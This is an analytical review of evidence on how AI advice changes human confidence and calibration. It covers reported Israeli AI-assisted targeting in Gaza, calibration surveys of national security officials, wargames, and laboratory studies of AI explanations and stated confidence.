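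Some evidence suggests that the labels affected how cadets felt. When asked how the labels had influenced them, cadets who saw correct labels on clear footage reported no effect in 52 percent of cases. With incorrect labels on blurred footage, they reported a negative influence in 45 percent of cases and a positive one in 22 percent, but they made no more mistakes than they did without labels. A label that contradicts what a gunner sees may be unsettling without changing the decision. Asking cadets to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 could have shown this.

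### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known claims about soldiers and AI advice come from journalism. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published testimony from intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched known militants' characteristics. According to Fortune (2024), the list of potential targets reached as many as 37,000 people at one point. Officers knew the system was only 90 percent accurate but spent seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man. The officers were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

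One officer, quoted by Space War, described spending 20 seconds on each of dozens of targets a day and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." If the officers' account is right, the officer did add almost no value, because checking that a target was a man could catch a woman listed by mistake but could not distinguish a militant from a male civil defence worker with similar phone records.

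The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement quoted in a report archived by the AI Incident Database, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. A spokesman said an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target in a separate process. The military has since repeated in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* that trained people make the decisions.

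Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two accounts partly agree, since both describe a machine doing the initial review. They differ on whether anyone does a proper analysis afterwards. If someone does, a 20-second approval at one stage might be harmless, but otherwise it is the only human check. The time an officer takes doesn't show which account is right. It doesn't measure accuracy or confidence either, since an officer who feels like a rubber stamp may have no confidence in the target.

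Shereshevsky replies that such claims need testing, because legal and ethical scholars often assume that people will defer to AI recommendations, and repeat this so often that it may become conventional wisdom before anyone knows whether it is true. This is a fair criticism of scholars who cite automation bias as an established fact about targeting. It is less persuasive against the officers' testimony, which is hard to check but is still evidence about what happened in a particular unit. Shereshevsky also acknowledges that *Black Box Warfare* is a single study with clear limits.

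The survey experiment and the reports of hasty targeting in Gaza could both be right, because the conditions were so different. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the reported haste to a likely mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. Only automation bias involves trusting the machine, and a survey experiment with a few simulated decisions reproduces little of the pressure or fatigue. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, whereas spending an hour on each would take 37,000 hours. An officer might distrust the AI and still approve its targets quickly because superiors want more of them.

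Another of Schneier's readers suggested that participants may also have behaved more carefully because researchers were watching. The University of Haifa's project page cites the reports from Gaza as background to the study, so some of the personnel may have known about the criticism of officers who approved AI targets without thinking.

Soldiers in the experiment discounted AI mainly when a strike would cause high collateral damage, but what counts as high can change. According to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation cited by the NZ Herald, the accepted number of civilian deaths rose to about 15 for one low-level Hamas member during the war in Gaza. A former military legal adviser put the 2014 ratio at one civilian for a high-level target. Software also helped estimate how many civilians were nearby, so an officer who became more cautious only when the expected harm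 looked high would be relying on software to judge when caution was needed.

The military could test the competing accounts with its own records. For each recommendation, it would need the source, the time the officer spent, the decision, and any later finding that the target was wrong. Those records would show whether officers rejected mistaken targets more often than genuine ones, but not how confident they were, unless officers had also been asked to report it.

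Individual skepticism may matter less than the number of targets. Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) argues that AI helped Israel kill more Palestinians than ever before by producing targets at unprecedented speed and making mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Shereshevsky, who doubts that automation bias has been shown, also considers speed the greater risk. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. If officers approved 90 percent of the analysts' targets and only 45 percent of the AI's, they would still approve about 8,200 AI targets a year, compared with 90 from the analysts.

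## Wargames and surveys of national security officials

It is hard to judge whether AI makes national security officials overconfident without knowing how overconfident they already are. Jeffrey Friedman measured this in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* by surveying 1,894 officials between 2015 and 2023. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and about three quarters were serving military personnel, the rest civilians. All were attending one of four advanced military education programs, such as the US National War College. In most classes over 90 percent of students took part, which limits self-selection.

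Each official read 30 to 40 statements about international affairs and estimated the probability that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Most of the statements were about facts that could be checked immediately. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, and Friedman scored these later. The surveys therefore collected confidence stated as a probability on many questions with known answers, which most of the crisis experiments lack.

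### Ninety percent sure and right 57 percent of the time

When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50 percent every time.

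The officials knew something about the subject, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every statement.

The officials were also too ready to believe that statements were true. Friedman randomly gave some officials one version of a question and others its opposite, such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram or the other way round. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100 percent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110. If the same happened with a missile warning, officials would rate the threat as about 10 points more likely when asked for the chance that the warning was real than when asked for the chance that it was false. An experimenter who asked the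 AI group one version and the control group the other could mistake this difference for an effect of the AI.

The officials answered the survey quickly, and they presumably put more work into real decisions. Friedman cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes's analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found the analysts underconfident. The survey results are therefore a better guide to an officer with a few minutes to react than to a team that has spent weeks on an assessment. Calibration also depends on the questions, because a set with many surprising answers makes almost anyone look overconfident. Friedman used more than 250 questions and found the same pattern in virtually every subset, so a few trick questions cannot explain the result.

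### Two minutes of training

Friedman also tested a remedy for overconfidence. Before taking the survey, a random group of 689 officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been badly overconfident, with a graph showing by how much, and that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. Another 643 officials took the survey without reading this.

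The trained officials had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. The trained officials' answers were an average of 23 points away from 50 percent, compared with 28 for the others, and Friedman attributes 91 percent of the improvement to this extra caution. The training barely changed how well officials told true statements from false ones. Even with training, their average score was worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50 percent every time.

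A general warning of this kind works only if people are overconfident to begin with, so it would probably have made the Canadian analysts' forecasts worse. It also doesn't help people tell good AI advice from bad. None of the study's participants had an AI to consult, and each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the caution lasted afterward.

### Why the starting point matters

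The same rise in confidence harms calibration more when people are already overconfident. Suppose an AI agrees with officials who are 90 percent sure and right 57 percent of the time, raising their confidence to 95 percent but not their accuracy. The calibration term of their Brier score grows from 0.33² to 0.38², an increase of about 0.036. For people who started out perfectly calibrated, a five-point rise would add only 0.0025.

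An experiment that includes an AI can show how the AI affected the gap between confidence and accuracy only if a comparison group answers the same questions unaided. In Friedman's surveys, that gap was 33 points without an AI. If officials with an AI were 90 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time, their 30-point gap would not be enough to show that the AI made them overconfident, and the AI might even have narrowed the gap.

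### Which AI systems officers say they trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which measures how much each feature of a product matters by showing people imaginary products with randomly combined features. The officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. Each officer saw nine versions, which varied in nine features, and rated their trust from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

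| Feature | Comparison | Change in average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | Most against fewest | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum against moderate | +0.11 |
| Autonomy | Full against shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Regulation | International against none | +0.09 |
| Purpose | Collecting intelligence against strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High against medium | +0.05 |

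It made no detectable difference whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or which other countries had it.

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the officers' ratings seem to reflect more than expected reliability. Precision is the feature that most directly describes how often the AI is right, and officers trusted more precise systems more, much as the West Point cadets gave more weight to sources described as tested. But civilian deaths had the largest effect on the ratings, and one officer explained their rating by the "ratio of civilian casualties to US soldiers saved." An officer could expect a system to work as designed and still give it a low rating because of what it was designed to do.

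This experiment measured officers' trust in AI, which differs from decision confidence, or how sure they are of their own judgment. An officer who distrusts an AI may be very sure that ignoring it is right, while one who trusts it may become less sure of their own view when it disagrees. The officers made no decision for which confidence could be measured, and the AI had no true accuracy to compare with their trust.

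The experiment also provides less evidence about AI advice than its title suggests. Lushenko interprets the ratings as trust in AI for strategic-level decision-making, but the officers rated a technology used by troops, not an AI advising a leader. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from the battlefield to the war room, and suggests that scholars who doubt this rerun the survey with other scenarios, for example about deterrence or ending a war. That would be worth doing, because an officer who wants a human to approve every strike might not object to an AI that only summarizes intelligence.

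### Two wargames about AI, neither with AI advice

Two American wargames are often relevant to discussions of AI and escalation, but neither tested how AI advice affects players. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran the earlier one in 2023 and described it in *Algorithmic Stability*. Its 29 players, who each had at least ten years of national security experience, played a fictional nuclear power, Green State, whose ally was under pressure from a nuclear rival, Purple State. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple State had built AI into its military and government. The other group knew that Purple State had AI but not how Purple State used it. Everything else was the same for both groups, including Purple State's moves, which the designers had fixed in advance.

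What players knew about the rival's AI did not significantly affect how forcefully they first responded, which parts of Purple State's military network they targeted, or how much nuclear risk they saw in their own choices. They rated that risk from 1 (none) to 6 (a large-scale nuclear attack on civilian targets). No one could score these ratings for accuracy as threat estimates, because they describe how bad the escalation might be and not how likely it is.

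The exception came in the third round, after Purple State had launched widespread conventional strikes. Players who did not know how that state used AI chose a stronger conventional response, arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate." CSIS suggests that ignorance about a rival's algorithms could cause escalation. It may, but this was one significant result among about six comparisons, and six independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one significant result even if there were no real effects. The players also talked in their groups, so one persuasive person could have swayed a whole group.

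The null results are no stronger, because with about 14 players in each group, the games could reliably detect only very large differences, of roughly one standard deviation. CSIS goes too far in concluding from the null results that AI "does not pose risks on its own."

In the second wargame, from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, 214 players in 48 teams recommended rules to the president for using an AI weapon system. The game's archive record, *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024), describes players deciding how to use "a new Artificial Intelligence tool to navigate the evolving crisis," which could suggest an adviser. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) explains that the tool linked the defenses of an American carrier group near Taiwan, told friend from foe and could fire by itself. Players could let the AI choose targets and fire, let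 it choose targets while a human decided whether to fire, or leave both decisions to humans. Under the middle option the AI would have been a decision aid for the ship's crew, but the players themselves never received its recommendations.

Some teams read that tests had found the system 70 to 85 percent accurate at assessing threats, and others read that it was 95 to 99 percent accurate. The researchers also varied the description of how well the crew had trained with the system. Neither the stated accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on the teams' choices. This is surprising, because the less accurate system would make at least three times as many errors. But with about 24 teams in each group, the game was likely to detect an effect only if it changed the share of teams choosing an option by around 40 percentage points or more.

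The teams may also have had good reason to treat the two systems alike. If 100 Chinese fishing boats came close to the ships and none meant to attack, a system that is 97 percent accurate would wrongly flag about three of them, and one that is 80 percent accurate would wrongly flag about 20. A team that considered even one mistaken sinking unacceptable would not let either system fire automatically.

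In the second half of the game, every team learned that the system had opened fire and killed Chinese fishermen, and then planned a response. Because every team experienced this failure, the game cannot measure how the failure changed their view of AI. The teams' choices depended on whether China seemed determined to take control of the area or to reduce tensions, so players paid attention to at least some of what the researchers varied.

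In November 2025, NATO defense attachés played through an Arctic crisis against an AI adversary, according to the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026). The organizers were testing whether the AI could plausibly act like a state, not evaluating the attachés' decisions.

### Confidence gained in discussion

Surveys don't capture what happens when officials talk to each other, which is how governments usually handle a crisis. Suppose six advisers start from even odds of an attack, read the same AI assessment, and each privately raise their estimate to 60 percent. If they treat one another's views as independent evidence, they would conclude that the chance is about 92 percent (odds of 1.5 multiplied together six times). But if their estimates all come from the same assessment, the right answer is still 60 percent. The AI may have moved each adviser only slightly, and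 most of the excess confidence may have come from the discussion afterwards.

Pogrebna and Paul report that in the European Leadership Network workshop's exercises, people who spoke confidently or seemed to have technical expertise tended to gain authority, although many groups also disagreed openly. Participants said that a provisional consensus was difficult to reopen. If a confident speaker has simply adopted the AI's view, the rest of the group may defer to the AI without realizing it.

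The workshop's summary states that trust in AI "was shown to be highly selective", but the evidence is weaker than this wording suggests because the report doesn't count how often the groups accepted or rejected the AI's output. The AI warnings about bias in the final round resemble Friedman's training, since both tell people about an error they are likely to make. Friedman could measure how much the training helped by using random assignment and questions with known answers, but the workshop's design doesn't allow this for its warnings.

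The 2026 conference paper *Devil on the Shoulder* argues that AI support may speed up decisions to use force and create "illusions of certainty" in crises. It states the worry about confidence inflation clearly but relies on theory and reported cases, so the claim is still a hypothesis that a wargame could test.

Organizers could test this by asking players for private threat estimates and confidence ratings before and after they see the AI's assessment, and again after the discussion. Comparison teams would discuss the same crisis without an AI, which would help separate the AI's effect on confidence from that of colleagues. A debriefing could then help explain why players' answers changed. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, argues that much of a wargame's value lies in how and why players decide, especially when organizers run it only once or twice.

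### Why the games cannot measure calibration

Knowing how players reached a decision does not show how often people with their level of confidence are right. For officials who say they are 90 percent sure, estimating that rate to within five percentage points would take roughly 380 independent judgments made at that level of confidence. Hoover's 48 teams all faced the same crisis, which the researchers designed to have no best course of action, so the teams' decisions could not be scored as right or wrong. According to War on the Rocks, wargaming usually involves small numbers of games and uncontrolled variables, mainly because resources are limited.

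Language models can play far more games than officials can, but they are a poor substitute for officials in these experiments. Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-4o, simulate the Hoover teams' discussions. The simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. Current models are much more capable and may imitate a committee better, but researchers would still have to check the models' stated confidence against that of real officials.

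It would be cheaper to collect more judgments from the people who already come to play. CSIS had fixed Purple State's moves in advance, so it could have asked players to estimate the probability of each move and scored their answers. Organizers could also write many smaller facts into a scenario, such as whether a convoy is carrying missiles or whether a radar fault caused an alert, and give players AI assessments of a random half of those facts. If 214 players judged 20 facts each, they would produce 4,280 scored judgments. Different teams should get different sets so that the results cover more facts, because 214 judgments about one convoy reveal little about the next. Friedman's surveys took about 20 minutes per class to administer, score and return with individual feedback, so a similar survey would fit into a break in most wargames.

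## Laboratory experiments on confidence after AI advice

The experiments that most directly compare confidence with accuracy use civilian tasks, such as picture puzzles, income guesses, party planning and film trivia. They are relevant to crisis decisions because participants rated their confidence in the same work that the researchers scored, and few of the military studies allow that comparison.

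AI advice can raise confidence with or without raising accuracy. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues found that both rose when people used AI for logic problems. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people with AI in that study scored about 3 points higher but overestimated their performance by about 4 points. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues found that only confidence rose when students were given explanations for AI answers they had already seen. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro found that people with access to bad AI advice were much surer of their answers but right about a third as often.

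### What explanations added

Cohen and colleagues tested 27 master's students on up to 16 RAVEN puzzles each. A RAVEN puzzle shows a grid of shapes that follows hidden rules, and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options. The students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise both after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation of it. The explanation was either a written rationale from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that most influenced a different model. The researchers paid the students for each correct answer and told them the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time.

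| Stage | Right answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. This confidence inflation was small, a rise of 0.2 on a five-point scale, which is equivalent to one rating in five going up by a point. Over the whole procedure, accuracy improved by about 12 percentage points and confidence barely changed, so students who began overconfident may well have ended up better calibrated, although this can't be determined from a five-point scale.

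No group took a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from looking again. Average confidence was flat after the AI's answer, possibly because students became surer when the AI agreed and less sure when it did not, as people did in the drone experiments. Disagreements were common because the researchers ended each block of eight puzzles early only if a student had disagreed with the AI four times.

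In the 206 trials in which a student's first answer differed from the AI's, explanations did not help students catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, students were right 34 percent of the time both before and after the explanation. Students who had initially rated their confidence at 1 adopted the AI's answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for those who had rated it at 5.

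Explanations were far more useful for verbal problems. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with advice from an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. Students who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 percent right, while those who also saw its written explanations got 72.5 percent right. The explanations helped students accept the AI's correct answers and correct its errors, perhaps because a reader can check a verbal argument more easily than a description of shapes. The experiment did not measure decision confidence, so it is unclear whether the explanations made students more confident or whether any increase matched their better results.

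An explanation can also lead people to neglect information the AI lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people predict hiring decisions with an AI's help. In the second half of the task, participants also saw a score for each candidate's personality fit, which they knew the AI did not have. They agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time when they saw only its recommendation and 81.7 percent when they saw its reasoning at length. The extra score improved accuracy by 18.2 points without the reasoning and by 15.0 points with it. Chen and colleagues did not measure decision confidence, but their result matters for an officer like Petrov, whose reasons for doubting a warning lay outside the system's data.

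### People who ask for advice

Participants in the experiments above received advice whether they wanted it or not. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) compared advice that people chose to receive with advice assigned at random. In their first study, 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and could ask for a plan written by ChatGPT. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people either to receive such plans for two of the four events or to work alone throughout. Before and after planning each event, participants rated, from 1 to 7, their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's information.

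To measure accuracy, the researchers used GPT-4 to count how many steps of a reference plan each participant had included. This method gives higher scores to people who copy a long list, and many participants copied the AI's. In the first study, 53 percent of the plans written with advice were more than 80 percent similar to the AI's text. Plans written with advice were more complete in both studies, but they more often lacked the steps that the researchers had secretly deleted from the AI's version. In the second study, people working alone included 25 percent of those steps, and people with advice included 18 percent.

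Receiving advice made people more confident in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues also conclude that it raised people's confidence in themselves, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average self-confidence after the task was the same with and without advice, though later ratings followed earlier ones less closely with advice (p = .042). In the fitted model, people who started out unsure ended up slightly more confident with advice than without it, while people who started out confident ended up slightly less so.

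The first study also appeared to show that advice weakens the link between confidence and accuracy. Among people who asked for advice, those with more confidence in themselves wrote slightly less complete plans. Among those who declined it, more confident people wrote more complete plans, but the relationship was so weak that it could have been due to chance. The second study found no such difference between people with and without advice.

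In the first study, people who asked for advice had less confidence in their own planning and more in the AI than people who did not. Comparing the two groups therefore cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of whatever led people to ask for it. The groups might have differed in how well they judged their own abilities even if the AI had given no advice.

The reversed relationship also has a simpler explanation. Participants gave the confidence ratings in this analysis before they saw any advice for that event, so the advice could not have distorted those ratings, but it did change the plans. Confident people who asked for advice copied less of it, and copying less of a long list makes a plan look less complete. This would produce a negative relationship even if everyone knew exactly how good they were at planning.

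Random assignment removes the selection problem, so the second study is better evidence of how advice affects people. But it does not show that advice is harmless to calibration, because participants also copied less, with 25 percent of plans closely matching the AI's text, and each person received advice only twice. Military users may select themselves too. If officers who consult an optional AI decision aid are poorly calibrated, the aid may be the cause, or officers who doubt their own judgment may be more likely to use it.

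### Borrowed confidence

ChatGPT's plans didn't include a confidence rating. When an AI does state its confidence, people's confidence in their own judgments may move towards it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *As Confidence Aligns* with 270 people, who used eight facts about a person to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone. They rated their confidence in each answer from 51 to 100 percent, and in the middle stage they did so before seeing the AI's answer to that question. The AI was right on 80 percent of its questions and stated an average confidence of 80.4 percent.

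The researchers measured alignment as the distance between a participant's average confidence in a stage and the AI's average of 80.4 percent. Someone who averaged 70 percent alone and 76 percent with the AI present would have moved from 10.4 points away to 4.4. The distance fell significantly when the AI appeared. It grew again after the AI was removed, but remained smaller than at the start. Participants' confidence moved closer to the AI's whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them, or made the decision while they watched.

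Among participants who used the AI's answer to revise their own, confidence differed from the AI's by an average of 7.9 points for first answers and 3.0 points for final answers. A closer match after advice makes sense, because anyone who adopts an answer from a well-calibrated AI should also adopt roughly its confidence. There is less reason to expect a match for first answers, which participants gave without knowing what the AI would say.

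Participants' unaided accuracy did not change and averaged about 64 percent over the experiment. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its 80 percent confidence took their confidence further from their accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level improved their calibration.

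Feedback weakened the AI's influence on participants' confidence. Half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right. After the AI was removed, the gap between their confidence and the AI's no longer differed significantly from the gap at the start. Among participants without feedback, the gap remained significantly smaller than at the start, and the researchers detected no weakening of the AI's influence after its removal. The effect of feedback was small, but it was in the direction one would expect if people use their results to correct their confidence.

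Li and colleagues had no group that answered all 120 questions without an AI, and every participant saw the same average AI confidence. They point out that a general boost from having a partner cannot explain the change, because some people who were more confident than the AI became less confident, while others became more confident. But unusually high and low averages tend to move towards the middle when measured again, which could produce the same pattern. A better test would vary the AI's stated confidence while keeping its answers the same.

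*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in photographs were of a type that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 cells, learning the correct answer after each one, then practised on 100 with an AI that was right about 94 percent of the time, and finally worked without it. One group saw cautious probabilities from the AI, another saw the same verdicts with much more certainty, and a third saw only the verdicts.

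Only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The calibration term of its Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041, which means the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency shrank from about 25 points to 20. Its participants had become more cautious in general, and the researchers found no sign that they had learned which cells were hard to classify. The caution helped because they had initially given probabilities of at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent almost half the time, but were right on only about 70 percent of the cells. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in all three groups.

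The cautious figures understated the AI's accuracy, but they suited people who were much less accurate than the AI. The more certain figures matched the AI's accuracy but did not improve the novices' calibration. They did not make it detectably worse either, perhaps because the novices' confidence was already so extreme. The results support Li and colleagues' main idea, that people can carry an AI's general level of certainty into their own work. The experiment lasted about an hour, so it cannot show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

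Whether adopting an AI's confidence is a problem depends on whether the person also adopts its answers. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave 159 people a similar income task. Those who answered first and then saw the AI's advice were more accurate and better calibrated than those with no AI. Cau and Spano attribute this to participants agreeing too much with the AI's predictions and confidence scores, not to critical assessment of its advice. A person who copies both from a well-calibrated AI will look well calibrated without judging anything, and will have no independent basis for noticing when the AI is wrong.

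### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Most of these experiments required participants to answer, but Marcoccia and colleagues let people decline in five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants with access to the AI saw its answer automatically in Study 4 and could ask for it in the other four experiments.

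| Study | Paid for accuracy | "Don't know", without and with AI | Right, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36%, 6% | Not reported |
| 1b | No | 44%, 3% | Not reported |
| 2 | No | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
| 3 | No | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| 4 | No | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

The most striking fall, from 44 to 3 percent, comes from Study 1b, which had 310 participants. Those who asked for advice saw one of three recorded answers from the AI. Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. When participants were not paid for accuracy, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. When they were paid, it was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

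If these ratings are read as percentages, people without AI were close to calibrated on average, with 30 percent confidence and 28 percent accuracy. People with AI averaged 76 percent confidence and 10 percent accuracy. The ratings without AI include those from people who had just said they did not know. Even if all of those people had rated their confidence at zero, the people who answered would have averaged only about 36 percent.

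The share of right answers fell by 18 percentage points, so the AI must have led people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right. Extra guessing cannot explain the fall, because guessing instead of saying "I don't know" cannot reduce the number of right answers.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the loss of "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. But participants, like those in the drone experiments, did not know how bad the advice was. Someone who doesn't remember the turtle and thinks an AI is right about such things three times in four should answer and be about 75 percent sure, which is close to the average confidence in Study 2. The experiment shows confidence inflation, since people became much surer of wrong answers, but not that they reasoned badly. It also cannot show how people respond to an AI that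 is usually right. The researchers also tried three newer models, which failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

Payments made people more careful but did not restore their willingness to decline questions. In the paid groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost by declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50 percent likely to be right. In Study 2, people without AI lost about 8 cents on average over the six questions, and people with AI lost about 38 cents. When the researchers repeated the payment rule before each question in Study 3, people with AI asked for its answer less often and were right more often, but they still declined only 8 percent of the time.

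Other research suggests that the findings extend beyond the film questions. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted the faulty assistant became less accurate and more confident. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender." Participants could not abstain, so the experiments cannot show whether they would have recognized that they did not know an answer.

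### When feedback is rare and the stakes are military

People need a fair amount of feedback to notice that their confidence has drifted. Suppose an analyst is right 64 percent of the time but feels 80 percent sure after working with an AI. Over 40 cases, the analyst would expect 32 right answers and typically get about 26, a shortfall that most people would notice. Over five cases, the analyst would expect four right answers and would get at least four about 41 percent of the time. An officer who learns the truth about only a handful of cases a year could therefore stay overconfident for a long time.

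In Li and colleagues' study, participants' confidence stayed closer to the AI's when they received no feedback, which is also often missing in military work. Exercises with known answers could provide some of that feedback, but they would not fully solve the problem, since the novices who judged blood cells were badly overconfident even though they learned the correct answer after each judgment.

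Higher stakes could make people more careful, as the small payments did in the film experiments, but military emergencies also bring time pressure. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw and Nave gave half of 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle, and participants still relied heavily on the assistant. In another experiment, paying people and telling them how they were doing did not stop faulty advice from lowering their accuracy.

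Inflated confidence is most harmful when it raises people above the level of confidence at which they act. In the paid version of the film quiz, answering was financially worthwhile only above 50 percent confidence. Average confidence was 38 percent without AI and 74 percent with it.

Commanders need to know whether operators still report that the evidence is insufficient after they start using an AI. A military unit could count such reports before and after introducing a decision aid, without knowing the correct answer in any case. A fall in the count would not prove harm, because a good aid supplies evidence that was missing before. To check for harm, the unit could add exercise cases in which the evidence is insufficient but the AI gives a definite answer anyway. It could then record how often operators report that they cannot tell, and how confident they are when they do give an answer.

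## Laboratory experiments on the confidence an AI states

The AI in Burga's test scenario estimated a 67 percent chance of attack. If such a system is well calibrated, an attack should follow about 67 of every 100 warnings that show this number. But a system that is right in 67 of 100 cases and displays "67 percent" every time is also perfectly calibrated, and its users cannot tell which 33 outputs to reject.

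An AI's stated confidence helps people decide when to follow it only if that confidence is higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this property metacognitive sensitivity and show that an AI with more of it can improve people's decisions even if it is less accurate. Suppose an officer is right 70 percent of the time. One AI is right 80 percent of the time and always displays "80 percent", so the officer does best by always following it and is then right 80 percent of the time. A second AI displays "95 percent" on half of the cases and "57 percent" on the other half, and it is right at those rates, so its overall accuracy is only 76 percent. But an officer who follows it at "95 percent" and otherwise relies on their own judgment will be right 82.5 percent of the time, provided their own accuracy is the same on both halves.

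This gain disappears if the officer ignores the number. An officer who always follows the less accurate system is right 76 percent of the time. People can respond to stated uncertainty by changing their answer, changing how sure they are of it, or looking for more evidence, but few experiments measure all three.

### Logic puzzles with confidence labels

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They then saw an AI's answer with an Italian phrase meaning that the system was "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident, and could revise their own answer and rating. The AI was a script that answered ten of the puzzles correctly.

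According to the abstract, accuracy rose by 20 percent when the AI's stated confidence was well calibrated and by 2 percent when it was miscalibrated. These are percentage points, because the researchers subtracted each person's accuracy before the advice from their accuracy afterwards. In a pilot study, people solved about 26 percent of the puzzles unaided. From that baseline, a relative rise of 20 percent would bring them to about 31 percent, while a rise of 20 points would bring them to about 46 percent.

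Fregosi and colleagues showed every participant the same AI and classed its individual outputs as calibrated or miscalibrated, so they did not compare a calibrated AI with a miscalibrated one. They counted an output as calibrated if it was right and highly confident or wrong and slightly confident. Eight puzzles met this definition, seven had the opposite combinations, and five had the middle confidence label. Calibration is usually a property of many outputs together. If an AI is right a third of the time when it is "slightly confident", that label may be appropriate, but this method would count each of those right answers as miscalibrated.

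| AI's answer | Label | Researchers' term | Odds ratio, harmful to helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | Calibrated | About 0.5 |
| Right | Low | Miscalibrated | About 6 |
| Wrong | Low | Calibrated | 0.14 |
| Wrong | High | Miscalibrated | 0.46 |

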